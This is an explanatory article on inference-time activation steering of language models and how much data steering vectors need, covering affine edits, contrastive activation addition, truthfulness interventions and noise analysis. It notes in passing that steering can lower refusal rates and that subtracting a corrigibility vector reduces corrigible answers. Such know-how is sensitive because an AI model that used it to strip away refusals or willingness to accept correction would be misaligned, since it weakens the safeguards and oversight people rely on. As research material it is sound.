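# Inference-time activation steering of language models and how much data it needs

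## How a running model's activations are edited, and what counts as data

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. It leaves the model's weights, the parameters set by training, unchanged. Researchers have used steering to make models refuse requests more or less often, to shift their tone and to reduce false answers. The older methods are prompting, which puts instructions into the input, and fine-tuning, which trains the weights further on new examples. Steering is appealing partly because, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering methods "usually require less data than conventional fine-tuning". How much less depends on the kind of edit and on which data one counts.

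Activation steering is only a few years old. Subramani and colleagues published *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* in 2022, and *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) cites it as earlier work that steered a model by adding a vector. In 2023 Turner and colleagues steered a model with the difference between its activations on two opposing prompts. The same year, according to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Zou and colleagues took the main axis along which activations varied under contrasting stimuli as the direction of a concept. Turner's group called the approach activation engineering and Zou's called it representation engineering, and both names are still used.

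### Where an edit goes in

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of d numbers. The width d often runs to several thousand. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and an activation is the vector it computes for one token at one layer. Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a matrix followed by a simple nonlinear function and a second matrix, works on one token at a time. Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, so if hₗ₋₁ is the activation that enters layer l, then

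aₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = aₗ + MLPₗ(aₗ)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives these equations, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity. Applying them layer by layer shows that hₗ is the token's initial vector plus everything the components have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into a score for each possible next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and begins again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass.

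Steering code interrupts the forward pass at a chosen layer, replaces the activation hₗ with an edited version h′, and lets the rest of the pass run as usual. Every later layer then computes from h′. The edit also affects later tokens, because attention in those layers uses information from earlier positions. A single edit can therefore change behaviour other than the one the experimenter intended to change.

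Researchers mostly choose the layer by trial and error. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes its single-layer edits at layer 20 in two models of different depth, which is 77% of the way up one and 48% up the other. Within a layer, the edit can be applied before the MLP, to the MLP's output, or to the residual stream after that output has been added. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that in one Llama model the MLP's output had only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the whole layer's output, so an edit confined to the MLP misses much of what the next layer receives.

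### One formula for most edits

Most steering edits have the form

h′ = Ah + b

where A is a d × d matrix and b is a vector of length d. Mathematicians call such a map affine. To see what the choices of A and b do, take a model of width two and the activation h = (2, 1).

The simplest edit adds a vector. Here A is the identity matrix I, which leaves h unchanged, and b = αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. With v = (1, −1) and α = 2, h′ = (2, 1) + (2, −2) = (4, −1). Every activation moves by the same (2, −2). Often v is the average difference between activations on texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not.

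Singh and colleagues proved that this plain shift changes activations least, in expected squared length, among affine edits that move the average activation for unwanted texts, μ, onto the average for wanted ones, μ′. An affine edit replaces each activation h with Ah + b, so it changes h by (A − I)h + b. The expected squared length of that change is the squared length of its average plus its variance. The average must be μ′ − μ, and choosing A = I makes the variance zero, so adding μ′ − μ to every activation achieves the minimum. The theorem does not establish whether the model's output will change as intended.

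If the edit must also match the spread of the wanted activations, A generally cannot be the identity. The edit also needs more data, because a covariance matrix has about d²/2 distinct entries to estimate, compared with d for an average. Singh and colleagues' solution for this case assumes covariance matrices of full rank, and a covariance matrix estimated from n examples can have full rank only if n is larger than d.

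Other edits keep part of an activation and discard the rest. Let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one. Uᵀh gives the coordinates of h along these columns, and multiplying by U rebuilds a vector from those coordinates alone. So setting A = UUᵀ and b = 0 gives a projection, which keeps only the part of h that lies in the subspace spanned by the columns. For example, if h = (2, 1) and U has the single column u = (0.6, 0.8), the coordinate of h along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the projection returns 2u = (1.2, 1.6).

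A removing projection instead deletes the activation's component along u. With A = I − UUᵀ and b = 0, the same activation becomes (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose coordinate along u is zero. Applying the projection again changes nothing. A full projection has no strength to tune, so tuning instead adjusts the number of columns in U, which is the number of directions removed.

Removing a direction differs from pushing the activations the opposite way along it. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with toxicity. A model whose activations no longer carry the distinction between toxic and harmless text may lose the ability to tell them apart, and could even write toxic text more often. Because activations rarely average to zero, removing a direction with b = 0 can also leave the coordinate at a value that the model seldom produces on its own. Setting b = μ − Aμ, where μ is the overall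 average, moves the coordinate to its average value instead. LEACE, an erasure method by Belrose and colleagues that Singh and colleagues build on, uses this b with a projection that also takes the covariance of the activations into account.

The last of the main edits moves an activation along v by an amount set by its coordinate along u. It uses A = I + vuᵀ and b = 0, so h′ = h + (uᵀh)v. For h = (2, 1), the coordinate uᵀh is 2, so with v = (1, −1) the result is (4, −1), the same as with the added vector. For g = (4, −3), the coordinate is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so this edit leaves g unchanged, whereas plain addition would have moved it to (6, −5). This kind of edit can in principle change some inputs and leave others unchanged, provided that u separates them. With v = −u, it becomes the earlier projection that removes the component along u.

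The point of insertion matters for some of these edits. Suppose that h = (2, 1) is the sum of aₗ = (1, 1) and an MLP output of (1, 0). Adding v to either the MLP output or the sum gives the same result, but the result of removing u depends on where it is removed. Removing u from the sum leaves a coordinate of zero along u. Removing it from the MLP output alone changes that output to (0.64, −0.48) and the sum to (1.64, 0.52), which still has a coordinate of 1.4 along u, all of it from aₗ.

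These edits are closely related to changes in the weights. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that adding a steering vector to the MLP's output is the same as changing its bias, the constant added after its last matrix. Similarly, projecting the MLP's output is the same as multiplying the last matrix and the bias by A. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single affine formula to describe steering vectors, fine-tuning of one layer and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters by adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. The methods differ in their number of parameters. For a square layer of width 4,096, full fine-tuning has about 16.8 million, LoRA with an inner width of 8 has 65,536 and a steering vector has 4,096. Having fewer parameters to estimate is one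 reason to expect that steering needs fewer examples, but those parameters may not be enough to produce the behaviour.

The formula does not cover methods that rotate the activation towards a target, pass it through a nonlinear function, or apply many small steps in sequence.

### Finding a subspace from examples

A projection needs a U, and one common way to get it from examples uses a cross-covariance matrix and its singular value decomposition (SVD).

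A cross-covariance matrix records how two sets of measurements vary together. Suppose that a model yields two activations for each of four texts, x and y, under two different conditions, and that both sets average to zero:

| Text | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−3, −4) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, −2) |

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix M is the average, over the texts, of coordinate i of x times coordinate j of y. For row 2 and column 1 this is (4 × 2 + (−4) × (−2) + 0 + 0) / 4 = 4. The rows of M are (3, 0.8) and (4, −0.6). The large entry 4 means that the second coordinate of x tends to rise with the first coordinate of y. If x and y do not average to zero over the texts, one subtracts their averages before multiplying.

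The SVD breaks any matrix into simple pieces and ranks them by size. For a 2 × 2 matrix it has the form

M = s₁u₁w₁ᵀ + s₂u₂w₂ᵀ

where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular vectors of length one, and so are w₁ and w₂. The singular values s₁ and s₂ are never negative, and the larger comes first. Read as an action on vectors, M sends w₁ to s₁u₁, and no other input of length one comes out longer. In the example w₁ = (1, 0), and M sends it to (3, 4), which is 5 × (0.6, 0.8). So s₁ = 5 and u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), the same u as in the projections above. The other piece has w₂ = (0, 1), s₂ = 1 and u₂ = (0.8, −0.6). Each piece contributes the square of its singular value to the sum of the squared entries of M, so u₁ accounts for 25 parts in 26, or 96%. Taking U to be u₁ alone keeps nearly all of the variation that x shares with y.

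When the second set of measurements is only a label, 1 for texts that show a behaviour and 0 for texts that do not, the cross-covariance has a single column. If there are equal numbers of each kind of text, that column is one quarter of the difference between the two groups' averages. The average-difference vector is therefore the one-column case of the cross-covariance, up to a scale factor.

SVD ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and the largest variation can have little to do with the behaviour of interest. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found this with principal component analysis, which amounts to an SVD of one centred set of activations. On texts about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the top component was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated the two kinds of answer.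 A small sample also limits how many directions SVD can find. Ten centred examples yield at most nine with a singular value above zero, however wide the model, and the weaker ones may reflect chance features of those ten texts.

### What counts as data, and what else an edit costs

Steering methods usually use contrastive pairs, which are two texts that share a prompt and differ in whether they show the target behaviour. The data budget of an edit is the number of labelled examples used to compute A and b. Yang and colleagues use 72 pairs for each concept and count them as 144 labelled examples, so a figure in pairs and a figure in examples can differ by a factor of two for the same data. Some methods in their comparison train only on the texts that show the concept, which are half of the set. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote all of the texts. Reducing the number of labelled examples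 matters less when a machine can write them on demand than when people have to collect them, as with rare failures or expert judgements.

Choosing the layer and steering strength also requires data. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes choosing the layer on a held-out validation set as typical practice. Im and Li chose the layer in a separate comparison, then tried six strengths on a validation set and reported results on other questions. Yang and colleagues tried 14 strengths for most of the adjustable methods and chose the one that scored best on the evaluation prompts, which they acknowledge may make the results look better than they should. With 500 concepts and ten prompts each, this required 70,000 generated and graded replies per method and model. An edit built from ten pairs may therefore depend on thousands of further trials, in which case a paper that reports only the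 ten pairs omits most of the data it used.

Some methods rely on networks that other people have already trained. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of many candidate features. Someone who has one can use one of its features as a steering vector without any new labelled pairs. HyperSteer uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs a steering vector for a target described in words, and it was trained on many concepts together. Ten examples of a new concept may be enough for such a system because it has already seen examples of the others. These methods reduce the new data needed by a user who has the trained network, but they are weaker evidence of how much data steering needs without one.

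The amount of offline computation is separate from the number of examples. A closed-form method computes A and b directly from averages and covariances, so the average-difference vector in Yang and colleagues' comparison took one pass over the data. A learned intervention fits its parameters by gradient descent, going over the same examples repeatedly while the model's own weights stay fixed. One such method made 18 passes, and another, which trains a shared network, ran for up to 80,000 updates. Barez and colleagues say optimised edits are more flexible but generally need much more computation.

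The remaining cost recurs with every token, because code has to apply the edit each time the model runs. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) timed this with EasySteer, their software for steering, on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They used vectors of zeros, so that the output would keep its length and only the speed could change. The figures are tokens per second:

| Edit | One request, up to 128 tokens | Many requests, up to 128 tokens | Many requests, up to 2,048 tokens |
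|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One vector, one layer | 60.6 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| One vector, all 28 layers | 53.3 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors, all 28 layers | 44.4 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

The heaviest setting reduces speed by 9% on a server that handles many long requests together, and by about a third for a single short request. Adding a vector takes little computation compared with the matrix products inside a layer, so most of the slowdown probably comes from interrupting the forward pass. The choice of software affects speed more. With an all-layer edit on many long requests, EasySteer ran at 7,074 tokens per second, while an older package, repeng, ran at 317.

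### How studies score the effect

Data efficiency is how much of its effect a method achieves with few examples, and the effect can appear as an absolute gain or as a share of what the method gains from all the data. The two can rank methods in opposite orders. A method that gains 0.16 points from a handful of examples and 0.2 from the full set recovers 80% of its effect. One that goes from 0.5 to 1.0 recovers only half, and is still three times as strong on the handful. Both figures also depend on the test. Four scores come up repeatedly in work on steering:

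- TruthfulQA MC1 gives a model one true answer and several false ones to a question that invites a common misconception, and counts how often the true answer gets the highest probability.
- TruthfulQA MC2 offers several true answers and measures the share of the total probability that the model puts on them.
- BBQ asks questions about social groups and measures how far the answers lean on stereotypes, separately for contexts that leave the answer open and contexts that settle it.
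- AxBench steers a model towards each of 500 concepts. A language model grades every reply from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, or zero if any of them is zero.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), by Alex Turner (TurnTrout) of the 2023 steering paper, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA with the question hidden. A rise in MC1 after steering can therefore reflect a shift toward certain kinds of answer as well as greater truthfulness. Evans, Chua and Lin responded with a new version of the benchmark in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025). Yang and colleagues use a two-choice form, so their scores are not directly comparable with MC1 or MC2. The open-ended version counts "No comment" as a truthful answer, as *TruthfulQA*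 (2021) states. An edit that merely makes a model evasive will therefore raise its truthfulness score, so experimenters also need to measure how informative the answers are.

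## Average-difference vectors: how many pairs they need

The number of pairs an average-difference vector needs depends on how many it takes to get a stable average, and on whether a stable average is enough to change behaviour. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its standard form, contrastive activation addition (CAA), also called DiffMean.

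### From pairs to a vector

The method starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. A question about corrigibility, for instance, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A gives consent and answer B refuses it. The experimenter makes two texts from each question by appending one letter or the other, runs both through the model and records the residual stream at the letter, at one chosen layer. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a difference δ for that question, and the steering vector is the average over n questions:

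v = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

When the model answers a user, code adds αv at the same layer to every token after the prompt. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Computing a vector took Panickssery and colleagues less than five minutes on one GPU.

Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so most of what the question contributes cancels in the subtraction. One text ends in A and the other in B, so the letters cancel only in the average, and only if A marks the wanted answer as often as B does. With ten questions and letters assigned by coin toss, about one set in three splits 7 to 3 or worse, and a 7 to 3 split leaves 40% of the letter difference in the vector. More pairs reduce this contamination, but they cannot remove a feature that accompanies the behaviour in every example. Contrastive covariance steering addresses that problem.

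Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviours from 290 to 1,000 pairs each and tested them on 50 other questions per behaviour. The corrigibility vector came from the smallest set, 290 pairs. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, adding it at strength 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector came from 1,000 pairs, but adding it slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, although it was meant to raise it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Larger strengths made open-ended text visibly worse, so the experimenters used a limited range.

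Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions, so the two methods can be compared on equal data. GPT-4 scored free-form answers out of 10 for how strongly they showed each behaviour. For corrigibility, the unmodified model scored 2.82, the steered model 4.70 and the fine-tuned model 6.49. Fine-tuning scored higher on five of the seven behaviours, and steering scored higher on sycophancy and the preference for immediate rewards. The fine-tuning settings had not been tuned, so fine-tuning's lead could have been larger. On this evidence, steering saved computation but did not make better use of the same examples.

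### The claim of a few hundred examples

A few months earlier, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) had applied a similar shift inside attention. Each layer's attention component has many heads, which work in parallel and each produce a short vector. Li and colleagues took TruthfulQA questions with answers labelled true or false and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones. They kept the 48 heads whose classifiers were most accurate on held-out questions; the best reached 83.3%. While the model generates text, the method shifts each of these heads' outputs along the direction from the head's average on false answers to its average on true ones. The size of the shift is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of the head's output in that direction.

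The abstract calls the technique data efficient because it finds the directions with "only few hundred examples", and a later passage gives the number as 40 samples. Both figures probably describe the same set. TruthfulQA has 817 questions and, in the form Li and colleagues used, 5,918 labelled answers, or about seven per question, so 5% of the dataset is 41 questions and roughly 300 labelled answers. They used another 5% for validation, for a total of 81 questions and nearly 600 labelled answers.

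With 5% of the questions, the method raised LLaMA-7B's main score, the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, from 30.5% to 43.5%. Supervised fine-tuning with 5% of the questions reached 36.1%. Putting the examples into the prompt reached 49.5%, and combining the prompt with the method reached 51.4%. With this little data, the method did better than fine-tuning but worse than prompting, which adds tokens to every request.

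The best-known result in the abstract, a rise in truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1% on the Alpaca model, used more data. Li and colleagues found the directions on one half of the questions, with about 2,960 labelled answers, and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The extra data may not have mattered much. On LLaMA-7B this two-fold cross-validation gave 42.3%, no better than the 43.5% from one twentieth of the questions, although the two results are not strictly comparable. When Li and colleagues enlarged the training set step by step, truthfulness levelled off early. Stronger shifts produced more replies of "I have no comment".

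### How fast the error shrinks

The average difference over n pairs only approximates μ, the average over all the pairs that someone could have written. Suppose that each pair's difference is δ = μ + ε, where the noise ε averages zero, has covariance matrix Σ and is independent from pair to pair. The steering vector v is then μ plus the average of n noise terms. That average has covariance Σ/n, so its expected squared length is tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, or the total variance over all coordinates.

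The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a space of thousands of dimensions, noise that spreads over many directions is nearly perpendicular to μ. Pythagoras's theorem then gives ‖v‖² ≈ ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n, and the cosine between v and μ is ‖μ‖ divided by ‖v‖:

cos(v, μ) ≈ 1 / √(1 + r/n), where r = tr(Σ) / ‖μ‖²

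The ratio r is the noise in a single pair relative to the signal. For example, if r = 30, the cosine is 0.50 at 10 pairs, 0.88 at 100 and 0.91 at 150. In general, a cosine of 0.9 takes about 4.3r pairs and a cosine of 0.95 about 9.3r. The model's width enters the formula only through the total variance, so an average can stabilize with far fewer pairs than the model has dimensions.

Joschka Braun measured how real vectors converge as pairs are added, in a master's thesis of June 2025 that was posted in February 2026 as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, drew 25 random subsets of each smaller size, and calculated the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the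 reference. For most datasets, the similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets and used 250 in the other experiments.

These cosines overstate the agreement with the true average, because the 500 reference pairs include the subset. The two vectors share part of their noise as well as the signal. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected cosine becomes

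√((1 + r/500) / (1 + r/n))

The table gives values calculated from the two formulas. In each cell, the first number is the cosine with the true average and the second is the cosine with a 500-pair reference.

| Noise ratio r | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.94 |
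| No signal (μ = 0) | 0 / 0.14 | 0 / 0.45 | 0 / 0.55 |

The overstatement is small when a dataset has a clear signal. A measured cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs, for example, corresponds to about 0.93 against the true average. But the overstatement is large when the signal is weak, and differences that were pure noise would still give a cosine of 0.55 at 150 pairs. A moderate cosine in this kind of test is therefore poor evidence that a vector reflects a real signal.

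Another measurement in Braun's thesis gives a rough value for r. The ratio of a single pair's difference to the steering vector, in length, was near 2 for the datasets that responded best to steering and above 4 for those that responded worst. By the same use of Pythagoras's theorem, a single difference is about √(1 + r) times as long as μ, so r is roughly 3 for the best datasets and more than 15 for the worst. A cosine of 0.9 would then take about 13 pairs for the best and at least 64 for the worst. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on the behaviour, and is highest for behaviours that steer least well.

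### Why a stable vector can still fail

Braun checked that last relation by repeating the test with 10 to 100 pairs and ranking the datasets by how well they steered. The vectors of more steerable datasets generally settled with fewer pairs. The error formula suggests why. Setting n = 1 gives the typical cosine between one pair's difference and the true average, which is 0.5 for r = 3 and 0.25 for r = 15. When r is small, the average settles quickly and resembles the individual differences, so adding one constant vector moves most prompts in roughly the right direction. When r is large, the differences point in many directions and no constant vector suits all the prompts. In Braun's data, closer agreement between the individual differences and the vector went with larger effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. This is a correlation, found in one model from 2023.

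More pairs cure only part of the problem. The expected squared distance between a new pair's difference and the estimated vector is

tr(Σ) × (1 + 1/n)

The 1/n term is the error in the estimate. At 100 pairs it adds 1% to the total, and the rest is the spread among the pairs, which more data does not reduce. Even a perfect estimate of μ accounts for only 1/(1 + r) of a typical difference's squared length, which is 1/4 for r = 3 and 1/16 for r = 15. Behaviour can change more than these fractions suggest, since much of the spread may come from wording that doesn't affect the behaviour.

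Braun's comparison of seven kinds of training prompt shows that vectors that stabilise with few pairs don't necessarily steer better. Some prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and left out the answer letter. For most datasets, vectors from just 10 such pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector, but they steered no better than vectors from the ordinary prompts, which converge far more slowly. They probably converged quickly because every pair in a set contains the same two instructions, which makes the differences similar whether or not they capture what drives the model's answers. All the tests used the ordinary question format, which may have favoured vectors trained on it. Vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 with each other, so a vector can be stable for one way of writing the pairs and quite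 different for another.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, had already shown that the effects vary widely from one question to the next. Most of their 40 datasets supplied 400 training pairs, enough for a cosine of about 0.96 even at r = 30. For each test question, they measured how the model's preference between the two answers changed as they raised the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, the preference moved away from the target behaviour on almost half of the questions. Repeating the search for the best layer on the worst datasets did not help. Datasets that were easier to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be easier to steer in a larger Qwen model (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that the differences come mainly from the behaviour and its examples.

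Part of the unevenness came from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training pairs, so the average contained little of the difference between them. Yet the same vector often worked better when the wanted answer had one letter rather than the other. The favoured letter was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for a dataset on self-awareness. Balancing the pairs cannot fix this, because the imbalance comes from how the model responds to the vector.

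Braun's later experiments gave similar figures. About a third of all test questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Changing the training prompts did not help, with between 29% and 43% of questions moving the wrong way depending on the kind of prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same pattern a month before the thesis, with no kind of prompt clearly better than the others. The count includes even the smallest change in the wrong direction, so a vector with no effect would score about 50%. On the worst datasets, steering therefore does roughly nothing on average, even with a number of pairs that Braun's own test had found sufficient.

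### Why average, and not fit a component or a classifier

The average is not the only way to turn pairs into a direction. Im and Li argued for it with an idealised case in which every wanted activation equals its unwanted partner plus the same vector:

h⁺ = h⁻ + v*

Every difference is then v*, and so is their average. The differences have no first principal component, because they are identical and so have no variance. A classifier trained to separate the two groups may find roughly the right direction, but its training does not push it toward the right length. Its direction can also drift away from v* as training continues, particularly with few samples. With fewer examples than dimensions, many directions usually separate the two groups perfectly, and the data do not determine which of them the model uses.

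Real pairs do not obey this assumption, as the spread in Braun's measurements makes plain. Im and Li also proved a result that does without it. For any distribution of pairs with finite averages, the expected squared error of a steering vector v is

E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖² = tr(Σ) + ‖μ − v‖²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = μ. This measure of error is idealised because it gives equal weight to all directions in activation space, including those that do not affect the output, and covers only the step from unwanted to wanted activations.

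Im and Li's experiments on Llama-7B-Chat support both the result and its limit. The table shows four of their seven behaviours. The first three columns of figures give the average probability of the wanted answer under each method, in per cent. The last two give the change in that probability on questions where the unsteered model already preferred the wanted answer.

| Behaviour | Average difference | Top component of differences | Classifier | Change, average difference | Change, classifier |
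|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 79.5 | −44.4 | +10.7 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 79.2 | −33.5 | +2.6 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 40.3 | −20.8 | +1.4 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 54.5 | 43.1 | −53.3 | +7.4 |

The average-difference vector gave the highest overall probability on all seven behaviours. But on questions the model had already answered correctly, it made the model worse for all seven, while the classifier's vector made it better. When an activation already shows the behaviour, adding v moves it past the region that the wanted examples occupy. The average can therefore be high even when steering makes the model worse on many questions.

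The advantage was less clear on open-ended questions. The average-difference vector did better on four behaviours and the classifier's vector on three. The classifier's vector led by a wide margin on corrigibility, where the gap between the scores GPT-4 gave at strengths 1 and −1 was 7.58 points, compared with 2.28 for the average-difference vector.

In this comparison, Im and Li used the classifier's direction to represent inference-time intervention. But when Li and colleagues tested both directions on their selected heads for that method, the shift between averages scored 42.3% on TruthfulQA, against 34.8% for the classifier's direction. They used the shift between averages in their other experiments and the classifier mainly to choose the heads.

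### More pairs allow a stronger push

More pairs can help even after the direction has mostly settled, because they affect how strongly one can steer the model. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied the number of examples and the steering strength in Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 grading the replies. With small datasets, expression of the trait peaked at low strengths and then fell, whereas with larger ones it kept growing as the strength rose, and quality collapsed only at higher strengths. The published curves cover only one of the 50 behaviours, the persona of a vegan advocate, so the size of the benefit for other behaviours is uncertain.

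The noise model predicts this pattern. An estimated vector contains the full μ plus leftover noise, and raising α multiplies both. At r = 30 and n = 10 the leftover noise is about 1.7 times as long as μ, and it pushes the activation in directions unrelated to the behaviour. The strength that minimises Im and Li's squared error for such a vector is

α = 1 / (1 + r/n)

which is 0.25 at 10 pairs and 0.77 at 100. Bas and Novak also noticed that the raw difference between positive and negative examples became smaller as they added data. The model predicts that too, since a noisy average is longer than the true one. The best strength for a vector from few pairs will therefore generally be too low for a vector from many, and a fair comparison of data budgets has to tune the strength again at each size.

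The examples can also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In their standard set-up, Bas and Novak combined each of ten prompts, five calling for a behaviour and five for its opposite, with 20 questions, for 200 examples per behaviour. Noise from the questions averages out over 20 questions, but noise from the wording of the prompts averages out over only five prompts, so n in the error formula would be closer to 5 for that part of the noise.

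Bas and Novak found no relation between a behaviour's steerability and the size of the gap between its positive and negative examples (the correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.05), but Braun found that better separation went with better steering. The two studies used different models, behaviours and tests, and only Braun divided the gap by the spread of the activations along the steering direction. In the error formula, too, a large gap helps only if the noise is not equally large.

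In Bas and Novak's results, steering worked much better for personality traits than for imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie. It scored 90.8 out of 100 for expressing traits, against 87.9 for prompting the same model, but 51.4 against 89.1 for imitations. They suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but cannot easily supply the knowledge that a role requires. Steering also made answers much less relevant and coherent. Over all trials, relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering and 78.6 and 82.4 for the prompted models, while coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3.

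## Directions from one or a few examples

Averaging a handful of pairs gives a usable vector only when the noise in each pair is small. Gradient descent can produce a vector from a single text by adjusting the vector until the model assigns high probability to that text. However, the resulting vector may not produce the behaviour that the text was meant to illustrate.

### Fitting a vector to one text

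Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, fitted a separate vector to each sentence they wanted GPT-2 to write. They started from a random vector v, added it to the activations at a chosen layer and computed the loss

L(v) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, v)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the sentence. The loss is low when the model, given the correct tokens so far, finds the next one probable. An optimiser then moved v a small step in a direction that lowered the loss, and repeated this many times. GPT-2's weights stayed frozen, so only the 768 numbers in v changed. Computing the step is simple. The edited activation is h + v, so a small change in v has the same effect as an equal change in every activation that receives it, and the gradient for v is the sum of the gradients for those activations.

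To test a vector, Subramani and colleagues gave GPT-2 only a start-of-text marker and had it pick the most probable token at each step. They used 64 sentences from each of four sources, including film dialogue and Wikipedia, and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words and reaches 100 for a perfect match. Vectors added after the attention component of layer 6, halfway up the model, scored 100. Adding them only at the first token still gave 99.8. Vectors added just before the final matrix scored 6.7, probably because no layers remain to combine v with the context. There, v changes each token's score by the same amount at every step, so it cannot encode a sequence.

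This accuracy is less surprising given how much information a vector can hold. Specifying one token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so the longest sentences, at 128 tokens, need about 2,000 bits, or under three bits per coordinate of v. Subramani and colleagues argue that the vectors draw on the model's knowledge as well as storing the sentence, because points between two vectors also produced meaningful text. Still, each vector corresponds to a particular sentence rather than a behaviour.

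They set no limit on the vector's length (its norm). A limit matters more when the aim is to change behaviour on many prompts. The loss on one text can keep falling as v grows, because a longer push may bring the wanted tokens' probability ever closer to 1. Meanwhile v swamps what the activation carried about the prompt. If an activation has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns it by 27 degrees, and one of length 20 turns it by 63. A simple remedy is to choose a maximum length R and shrink the vector after any step that exceeds it:

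v ← v × min(1, R / ‖v‖)

Another is to add a penalty to the loss based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. These penalties usually compare the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original model's, so they limit the change in output but not the vector's length. Choosing R or the weight of the penalty requires more prompts, as does choosing a steering strength.

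### What one example leaves open

A steering vector v can fit an example, making the loss low on that text, without identifying the behaviour, which requires producing it on prompts and in wordings not used in the fitting. To first order, changing v by a small amount Δ changes the log-probability of token t by gₜᵀΔ, where gₜ is that token's gradient. Ten answers of 20 tokens each supply 200 gradients. In a model of width 4,096, any Δ perpendicular to all of them leaves the fit unchanged to first order, and such changes fill at least 3,896 dimensions. The same changes could matter a great deal on other prompts. Limiting the length of v favours shorter solutions, which aren't necessarily the ones that generalise.

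Subramani and colleagues saw a mild form of this. They fitted eight vectors from different random starts to each of 64 sentences, and all eight worked for 63 of the sentences. The eight vectors differed, but in a sample of 20 sentences, vectors for the same sentence were much closer to each other than to those for other sentences, and their average worked nearly as well (99.4 BLEU).

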